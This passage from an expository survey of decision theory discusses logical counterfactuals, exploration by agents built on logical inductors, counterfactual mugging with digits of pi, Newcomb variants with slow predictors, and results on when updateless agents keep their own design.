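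Eisenstat also pointed out that the market would get this problem right if its prices were always logically consistent and it gave probability 1 to everything already proved. "If the agent takes $10, it gets $10" is easy to prove, so the probability that it takes $10 and gets $10 would equal the probability that it takes $10. This fixes the expected payoff conditional on taking $10 at $10. He says this doesn't help with the problems that motivate the approach, where the agent can't prove its payoffs and has to generalise from experience. Benson-Tilsen sketches a variant in which traders receive the agent's action as an input, but expects it would probably have spurious counterfactuals too.

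Exploration corrects the price. Suppose the agent takes either note whenever the market puts the chance of its taking that note below 1%. The rich trader's bets about $10 then sometimes count, and the trader loses them. In the long run, the agent takes $10 about 99% of the time. The obvious drawback, according to Garrabrant, is that an agent that makes many decisions might do something disastrous in the other 1%.

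He considers another problem more serious. Change the game so that the agent gets its note plus $100 multiplied by the market's probability that it would take $5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, but with the agent's own beliefs as the predictor. The payoffs are:

| What the agent usually does | Payoff on days it takes $5 | Payoff on days it takes $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes $5, so the market's probability of this is 99% | $104 | $109 |
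| Takes $10, so the market's probability of taking $5 is 1% | $6 | $11 |

Whichever amount the agent usually takes, it earns $5 more on days when it takes $10, because the market doesn't know when it will explore. It therefore learns to take $10 and averages $10.95 a day, whereas it would have averaged $104.05 if it had kept taking $5 on 99% of days. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The agent does well when it defects as an experiment, because the opponent doesn't predict it. A much more powerful predictor could foresee each experiment and respond as it would to habitual defection, and the agent would then learn to cooperate.

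UDT1.01, a later version of updateless decision theory that uses logical inductors, has a related weakness. It needs to estimate how much an action in one situation affects payoffs in others. Traders in the inductor can push a price to an extreme by betting fractions of a cent, so they can make the agent's actions in many situations look important at almost no risk. This can lock the agent into terrible decisions. Setting the estimates by auction would force traders to put down a substantial amount of money for each such claim and wait for a refund, but nobody has worked out the details.

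### Choosing which facts to hold fixed

Drescher thought the example of 6 and 7 showed that there are several kinds of "if", each holding different facts fixed. In his metacircular decision theory, the agent chooses which kind to use. For each set of facts she could leave out when evaluating her actions, she works out which action she would pick and how well things would go. She adopts the set with the best result and repeats the process until her choice of set no longer changes.

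In the example with 6 and 7, she would leave out the fact that she always maximises. Her calculations then give 6 and 7, she picks action 7, and she has no reason to revise what she left out.

Yudkowsky objected that she already needs some decision theory to work out what would happen if she left out different facts. Starting with different theories may lead to different stable results. If she is a causal decision theorist at 7 a.m., she would adopt timeless reasoning for predictors who examine her after 7 a.m., since her change of method would physically affect what they find. She would keep causal reasoning for predictors who examined her earlier, because changing now can't affect what they did. Using this mixed method, she would choose to keep it, so the process stops there. He therefore saw metacircular consistency as a test for decision theories, not as a complete theory.

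The same thing can happen with the two notes. If the agent starts out believing that taking $10 would pay nothing, she will calculate that any method that leads her to take $10 would also pay nothing, so she will keep her old method. Drescher conceded that he had specified the proposal hastily and too simply. He still wanted a higher-level test for choosing between kinds of counterfactual, because people aren't built to follow timeless decision theory and would need to be persuaded that it is best.

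### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, try to do without logical counterfactuals. Most theories of learning agents separate the agent from its environment, but in this one each of the agent's hypotheses describes an entire universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. To evaluate an action, the agent conditions on taking it. It updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, as it would after an observation, and then predicts what comes next. Meulemans and colleagues set functional decision theory aside, partly because it is hard to formalise in their framework.

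Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma repeated many times between two identical agents that don't know they are identical. In each round, both agents get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. An agent that conditions on its own action expects to do better by cooperating if it thinks the other player is more than 50% likely to be a copy.

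Suppose each agent starts with a 20% probability that the other is a copy. Both defect at first. After a while, they reach a point where a policy drawn at random from their prior beliefs would have had only a 20% chance of defecting this many times. If the players are copies, one such coincidence explains the history, but if they are independent, it takes two. The probability that they are copies is now

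(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 56%,

so both switch to cooperating, and they cooperate from then on. But if the prior gives policies that always defect a probability of 25% or more, the agents never become confident enough, and defect for ever.

The agent never has to suppose something impossible in this reasoning, as long as it gives every action a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues explicitly assume this. The assumption is easy to satisfy, for example by including a hypothesis in which everything happens at random, but it only guarantees that the conditional probabilities exist. When the agent is almost sure that it will cooperate, its beliefs about defecting come from unlikely hypotheses that it has little chance to test, much like the cosmic ray.

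The difficulty is clearer in the limit, where the agent becomes certain of its own action. Meulemans and colleagues then define the missing probabilities through a series of beliefs that approach certainty. In one such series, both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the agent becomes certain of mutual cooperation but still believes that if it defected, the other player would too. Another series could instead give probability ε to the agent defecting alone. The agent again becomes certain of mutual cooperation, but now believes it would get 3 if it defected. It cannot determine from its observations which series to use.

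So the problem of untaken actions returns. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any deterministic behaviour can be optimal under some set of beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts. For example, an agent might always take $5 because it believes that taking $10 would lead to disaster. The result applies when agents have to learn the payoffs of their actions. In repeated games where they know the payoffs and see each other's moves, fewer false beliefs can persist.

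Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents have to explore. An agent may try an action out of curiosity if it expects to learn something useful, but curiosity often isn't enough if it expects a catastrophe. They also define a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which a probability distribution from outside the agent specifies what would follow from untaken actions. The agent can then evaluate every action, but only because someone else has decided how its choices relate to those of other agents.

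### An experiment with Newcomb's problem

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, ran a learning agent on a small version of Newcomb's problem. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities, and picks the policy with the best worst case. The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. If the predictor's accuracy is c, the average winnings are:

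always one-boxing: 10c

always two-boxing: 11(1 − c) + c = 11 − 10c

One-boxing and two-boxing have equal average payoffs when the accuracy, c, is 0.55. In the simulations, the agent one-boxed when c was higher and two-boxed when it was lower. When c is 0.9, for instance, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2.

The agent had the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and it calculated the value of each policy directly. Aryal and colleagues say it had nothing to learn in this test. The experiment therefore shows that the program can pick the best policy when told how forecasts depend on policies, but not how an agent could learn that dependence. Aryal and colleagues also say their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, unlike an evidential decision theorist, but this experiment can't confirm that because both agents one-box.

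### How many logical counterfactuals does an agent need?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that functional decision theory lacks a general account of logical counterfactuals, but argue that an agent needs only those in which her own decision function has a different output. She does not have to work out, for example, what would follow if 123 × 456 were 56,086.

This makes the task smaller, and in simple cases it is enough. With the two notes, the agent can go through the universe's program, replace every call to her own program with "$10", and run the result. It pays $10. She then does the same with "$5" and gets $5. She needs no proofs about her own behaviour, so Löb's theorem doesn't cause trouble. Dai's updateless agent can handle Drescher's numbered actions in much the same way, by treating the problem as a program that computes each action's value.

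But the class limits only what the agent supposes. The consequences can involve any computation related to hers, such as a predictor's rough model of her or a digit of pi that helped to fill a box. The examples of 6 and 7 and of the two notes also involve only suppositions about the agent's own output, and the reasoning still went wrong. Restricting the class doesn't determine which other facts she should change along with that output.

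Replacing calls to her program also works only if she recognises every copy of it. If she overlooks a rewritten copy that the predictor runs, she will treat the forecast as fixed, take both boxes and find box B empty.

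## Deciding whether to act on a logical fact once you know it

In the earlier example of a ticket that depends on a digit of pi, computing the digit for free could only help the bettor, because nobody else's behaviour depended on whether the bettor did so. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, learning a fact for free can leave the agent worse off.

The original problem uses a coin toss, and *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose a perfect predictor computes a distant digit. If it's odd, he asks the agent for $100. If it's even, he gives her $10,000, provided that she would have paid the $100 had it been odd. She knows these rules but hasn't computed the digit, so she gives each parity a probability of 0.5. A policy of paying is then worth

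0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once she has computed the digit and found that it's odd, paying only costs her $100.

Suppose she can sign a binding contract to pay. She would sign it before computing the digit, but if she computes the digit first and finds that it's odd, she will refuse. The predictor foresees this, so he won't give her the $10,000 if the digit is even. Computing the digit before signing therefore lowers her expected winnings from $4,950 to nothing.

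Causal and evidential decision theorists need the contract. An updateless agent doesn't, because she still judges the two policies by the probabilities she had at the start. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai's agent pays in the coin version even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as paying makes a forecast of paying sufficiently more likely. With these payoffs, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough.

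### How the predictor finds out what she would have done

The 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. If the game uses this digit, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been odd. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests that he edit her program, replacing every check of whether the digit is odd with the answer "yes". He then runs the edited program and sees whether it pays. This involves no contradiction, because he never makes the calculation produce a wrong answer.

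A commenter asked how the predictor would edit a program to find out what it would do if 1 were even, and argued that such questions have no objective answer because the result depends on how he chooses to make the edit. The predictor's task is easier if he announces the digit's parity and the agent doesn't check it, since he can then run her unedited program on the message "the digit is odd". Under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, another commenter pointed out that this doesn't work for an agent who checks. If the digit is even, it's unclear what she would have done after verifying that it was odd.

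One suggestion was that the predictor should assume she would pay when "if the digit is odd, she pays" has a shorter proof than "if the digit is odd, she refuses". Someone objected that this could penalise her just because the digit's parity had a very short proof. Proof length has also already failed as a way to judge what would follow from an agent's own actions.

Editing gives the agent a reason to pay that doesn't involve impossible worlds. When her program reports that the digit is odd, she may be the original agent facing an odd digit, or an edited copy the predictor is running because the digit is even. She can't tell which, so she should act as if she didn't know the parity.

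### Was the other outcome ever possible?

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for treating logical facts like coin flips, even though a coin that landed heads could have landed tails and an odd digit of pi could never have been even. In the argument, an AI has to write a program to play the game on its behalf, and the program will be able to compute the digit but the AI can't. The AI has to decide whether the program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it's odd. The AI should accept, so the program has to pay even after proving that the digit is odd.

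An agent that does what it would have wanted such a program to do must keep using its original probabilities for mathematical claims when it chooses policies, even after the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this conclusion startling, because the agent would keep making bargains to benefit copies of itself in worlds it knows are impossible.

A commenter replied that the two kinds of learning differ. An updateless agent that sees how a coin landed learns only where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds. Computing a digit shows the agent that some of those worlds never belonged in the collection, which is a reason to reevaluate the entire policy. The commenter tentatively concluded that the agent shouldn't pay.

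This objection is much weaker if the predictor picks the digit at random. The 10,001st digit is 5, so a policy of paying loses $100 if the predictor picks that digit, but it gains $10,000 if the predictor picks the 10,000th. Each outcome therefore occurs for some choice of digit. The dispute is harder to settle when only one digit could have been used.

The argument from writing a program also applies only to facts that the AI didn't know when it wrote the program. The AI would never have accepted a bet that it loses if 1 = 1. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* therefore holds that an agent too weak to compute the digit should agree to pay.

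Dai raised the same issue for bargaining in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One agent wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and a digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe. The one in control can make 10¹⁰ of its own product or let the other make 10²⁰ of theirs. Before they know the digit, each expects 0.5 × 10²⁰ of its own product if both commit to giving way, and 0.5 × 10¹⁰ if neither does. Once they know it, the one in control gains nothing by giving way. People who build an AI together could face a similar choice. They can fix the weight of each person's goals now, knowing the weights will probably look wrong once they understand the relevant mathematics, or they can let the AI set the weights later. Dai leaves open which they should do, and also asks whether they should bargain as if they knew even less than they do.

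### A fast agent and a slow predictor

In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns a digit unrelated to her. An agent can also be worse off after computing a forecast of her own choice. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem from Drescher in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent. The predictor is too slow to simulate her and relies on a general understanding of her decision theory and computing power, while she is fast enough to simulate him.

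She therefore computes his forecast before choosing. Once she knows it, supposing that she one-boxes no longer changes what she expects to find in box B, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating her, so he leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000. Ignoring her observations doesn't help, because she learned the forecast by calculation.

The post proves results for two formal versions. In both, the agent searches for a proof that some action yields a given payoff, starting with $1,001,000 and working down, and takes the first action for which she finds one. The versions differ in who has the stronger axioms. The weaker system is Peano arithmetic. The usual axioms of set theory are stronger, since they prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

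In the first case, the agent searches for proofs in set theory up to a limited length, while the predictor searches in Peano arithmetic without a limit. If the agent one-boxes, the predictor can prove it by tracing her program step by step. She can prove that his proofs are correct, so she knows that his forecast matches her act. She finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and one-boxes.

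Now swap the two systems. The agent can work out the forecast by running the predictor's limited search:

- If he fills box B, she proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, so she two-boxes.
- If he leaves it empty, she proves that two-boxing yields $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better, so she two-boxes.

The predictor can prove all of this within his limit, so he leaves box B empty. A commenter noted that the agent can't prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, which might make two-boxing reasonable. The commenter still found it worrying that she can prove one-boxing yields nothing but can't prove it yields $1,000,000.

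Dai had described a similar failure in 2009, in the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. Two similar but not identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma in turn, and player 2 sees player 1's move before choosing. An updateless player 2 ignores what it has seen, so it still treats the two choices as correlated, and both can cooperate. But if player 2 has enough computing power to simulate player 1, it knows player 1's move by calculation. It then has no uncertainty left to support a correlation, so it defects. Player 1 expects this and defects too. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets $1 instead of $3.

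Another commenter asked why player 2 would provoke mutual defection, when it could prove general facts about player 1 without simulating it. Dai answered that in his theory player 2 has no choice. A separate subroutine estimates the consequences of each action, and if it is built to be as accurate as possible, it runs the simulation. The agent optimises its actions, not how this subroutine works. Dai added this to his list of unsolved problems.

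### Choosing a policy before knowing too much

One remedy is to make the decision in two stages. Suppose the agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor, whose market prices improve day by day, and the decision is due on day n. The agent first runs the market for a much shorter time, perhaps log n days, and uses those early prices to choose a policy for how to act on whatever the prices turn out to be on day n. It then runs the market to day n and follows the policy.

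In the slow predictor problem, the early market hasn't yet computed the forecast, but it may have learned from similar cases that such forecasts are right 99% of the time. If so, it values "one-box, whatever the forecast turns out to be" far above "two-box". In counterfactual mugging, the early price of "the digit is odd" is about 50 cents, so the agent adopts the policy of paying. Since a policy can depend on later prices, the agent can still use what it learns when this does no harm. For example, the best policy for the earlier ticket is to buy it only if the digit proves to be even.

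Choosing early also helps with experiments. Garrabrant's exploring agent learned the wrong lesson because nobody could foresee when it would explore. If an early market chooses which policy to try, a predictor can foresee the experiment if it has more time than that market. The agent then learns what happens when it follows a policy predictably.

The same move probably fails for agents that search for proofs. An agent that stopped early could reason, "If I one-box now, the predictor can prove that I do, so I get $1,000,000." But to know when to stop, it would need to find a proof length short enough for the predictor still to foresee its choice and long enough for the agent to prove that the predictor's forecasts are sound. Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it unlikely that one length can meet both conditions. A logical inductor has a better chance, because it can learn from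 experience to trust a stronger reasoner without proving that the reasoner is sound.

Nobody knows how early the first stage should be. If it runs for log₂ n days, the agent uses the prices on day 23 to choose its policy for day 8,388,608, and a logical inductor's prices on any single day may be nonsense. If the agent waits longer, the prices may already reveal the digit or the forecast. Choosing "sensibly" has no definition here, so the natural answer, to use the earliest stage at which the agent can choose sensibly, doesn't settle the timing. Adding more stages, each used to set how the next choice is made, leaves the same question about the first one.

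The early market also can't compare every possible policy, because a full list of responses to every set of later prices would be far too long. In practice, the policy would have to depend on only a few important prices.

### A prior that doesn't learn the answers

Instead of an early market, an agent could use a permanent set of starting probabilities, or prior, for logical facts. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, calls for a "thin" prior, which has to meet several demands:

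- Calculating its probabilities more precisely must not bring in new logical facts.
- It must give sensible estimates of what would follow from each policy.
- It must let the agent use the results of later computations.

These demands are in tension because working out what would follow from a policy usually requires mathematics, and the prior isn't supposed to be updated on any more mathematical facts. Benson-Tilsen asks how someone can "meta-think without doing any actual thinking".

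An agent can have some logical facts built in from the start. It then can't profit from bets that depend on those facts, but it also won't change its mind when it learns them later. An agent that simply used a finite set of beliefs to choose which computations to run next would also be stable. Benson-Tilsen considers this unsatisfying, because little could be said about such an agent except that it does whatever looked best to it at one moment.

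A logical inductor doesn't supply a thin prior. Its traders run their own calculations and bet on the results, so the price of "the digit is odd" moves from about 50 cents to $0 or $1 without the agent explicitly updating on the digit. After that, the agent can't reliably use the market to find the probabilities it would have given if the digit had been different.

Garrabrant shows what this costs in a game that again offers $5 or $10. The agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor with much more computing power doesn't know b yet, but knows exactly how the agent would respond to each value. If b is 1, the agent gets a large bonus as long as the predictor forecasts that it would have taken $5 if b had been 0. With a bonus of $100, the payoffs are:

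| Policy | If b is 0 | If b is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take $5 if b is 0 and $10 if b is 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

Garrabrant's agent eventually takes $10 almost every time. When b is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. When b is 0, no bonus is available, so the agent has no reason to care about the forecast. An ordinary Bayesian could return to her prior for b and choose the policy that is best under that prior, but a logical inductor has no such prior.

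The structure is common outside thought experiments. Garrabrant points to poker, and to people who refuse to answer questions even when they have nothing to hide, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have something to hide. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with this structure and say it is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. If Alice shows her card whenever it's low, not showing it reveals that it's high.

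### The case against deciding early

An agent that commits to a policy early may be acting on foolish beliefs. In the game of chicken, suppose each driver starts out 90% confident that the other will notice an early commitment to go straight and swerve. With the payoffs used earlier, committing seems to be worth 0.9 × $4 = $3.60, compared with $3 if both swerve, so both commit and crash. Each had a reason to stop thinking about the other driver, because learning that the other had already committed would have led her to swerve. This danger grows as agents place more value on choosing early.

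A defender of updateless decision theory can answer that the theory never requires an agent to stay ignorant. When she learns something, she responds as her earlier self would have wanted. Her best policy is to use the information if it helps and to act as if she hadn't learned it if using it would be harmful. She can therefore learn anything without being worse off by the standards of her prior.

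I think this answers the charge that updateless agents are afraid of information, but it doesn't remove the danger in the game of chicken. The agent still has to decide beforehand which of her actions may depend on what she learns, and with a bad prior she can decide wrongly. She could avoid that mistake by deciding after she has learned everything, but then she would no longer be updateless. Two agents with different priors may also adopt conflicting policies. Demski and Garrabrant raise the related difficulty that the earlier self must foresee every situation. Real agents think of new possibilities as they go along.

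One compromise is for an agent to ignore her observations when choosing a policy, but to use everything she has calculated. This never discourages clear thinking, but she forgoes the $4,950 in the logical version of counterfactual mugging unless she makes a binding commitment before she calculates.

Another approach avoids early beliefs and relies on repetition. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) requires only that an agent who repeatedly faces decision problems learn to solve them approximately optimally in the limit. Suppose a predictor fills today's box according to what the agent did yesterday. Two-boxing gains her $1,000 today and costs her $1,000,000 tomorrow, so she should learn to one-box, without needing logical counterfactuals, if a dollar tomorrow is worth more than a tenth of a cent to her today.

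If the predictor looks only at her program, not her past choices, she learns to two-box. Some who favour the learning approach accept this result. They doubt that the problem is fair when the predictor is very weak, because a program that always defects could come with a note claiming that it defects only because it foresees her defection, and she shouldn't let such a note influence her.

Repetition doesn't help in the final round, when the agent has nothing left to gain from a good record. If the predictor can work out that she will two-box in that round, he leaves the box empty, and she would have done better to be someone who predictably one-boxes. If everyone knows which round is last, the same reasoning can also apply to earlier rounds. Repetition changes counterfactual mugging too, since an agent who pays in order to be trusted next time is making an investment. It is harder to say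 whether she should pay if she will never play again.

### When updateless agents keep their own design

If an agent would rather be a different kind of agent, its decision theory in effect recommends its own replacement. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when this doesn't happen. They say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. Causal decision theory fails this test in Newcomb's problem. The paper presents its theorems as mathematical sketches.

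They consider two versions of updateless decision theory. In both, E is an expected payoff that the agent calculates from its prior:

UDT 1.0: on observing o, choose the action a with the highest E(payoff | my response to o is a)

UDT 1.1: choose the policy π with the highest E(payoff | my policy is π)

An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button on two occasions. Each time, it knows whether this is the first or second press, but not what it pressed before. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If its prior probability that the other press is green is below one third, it presses red. An agent using UDT 1.1 evaluates both presses together and chooses green for both.

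For UDT 1.1, Demski and colleagues assume only that payoffs depend on how a policy behaves, so nobody rewards or punishes an agent merely for rewriting itself. Every policy that self-modifies then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modifying. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, since an agent that fixes every response in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later self. A realistic agent has to do new thinking later and can't predict exactly what it will decide. UDT 1.0 is closer to a realistic agent. To analyze it, they first assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good individually. This assumption rules out the trap with the buttons, and UDT 1.0 then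 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, but they call the assumption bold and unjustifiable.

Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion from assumptions that make the agent reason about its own procedure:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one response, which can't be the one that makes the change, and can't force another modification.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as pretending to modify oneself when that response would have happened anyway.
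- The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a response to its own maximising procedure as it would by fixing the best one now.
- It is certain that the response this procedure picks by itself is also the best one in combination with its other action.
- It is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will produce.

The third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An appendix gives another version of the theorem that replaces the third and fourth assumptions with similar ones.

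None of these theorems requires the prior to be accurate. An agent with absurd starting beliefs would judge any change to itself by those same beliefs, so it could be just as content with its design. The results therefore address the worry about agents that want to rewrite themselves, but not the worry about commitments based on foolish beliefs.

This matters most for logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor's early beliefs are "terrible", according to Demski and colleagues. They hope an updateless agent with such beliefs could still use later information whenever it had no good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging that costs $10 if a coin lands heads and pays $100 if it lands tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

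If the predictor considers only what she would do after seeing the practice tosses she saw, she should use them to estimate the probability of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. Nine heads in nine tosses would leave her indifferent, and after a tenth head she should refuse. If he instead considers what she would do after every possible series of practice tosses, she should ignore the ones she saw and pay.

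To extend this to calculations, one has to say what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. But a logical inductor doesn't assign prices to sentences long enough to describe all its own prices. Sam Eisenstat has devised a modified inductor that avoids this problem, and Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions to help it judge the consequences of policies. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would let UDT 1.0 work under logical uncertainty and lead to a more realistic theorem. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced an updateless theory for logical inductors, but it was not very good and did not lead to a theorem about self-modification.
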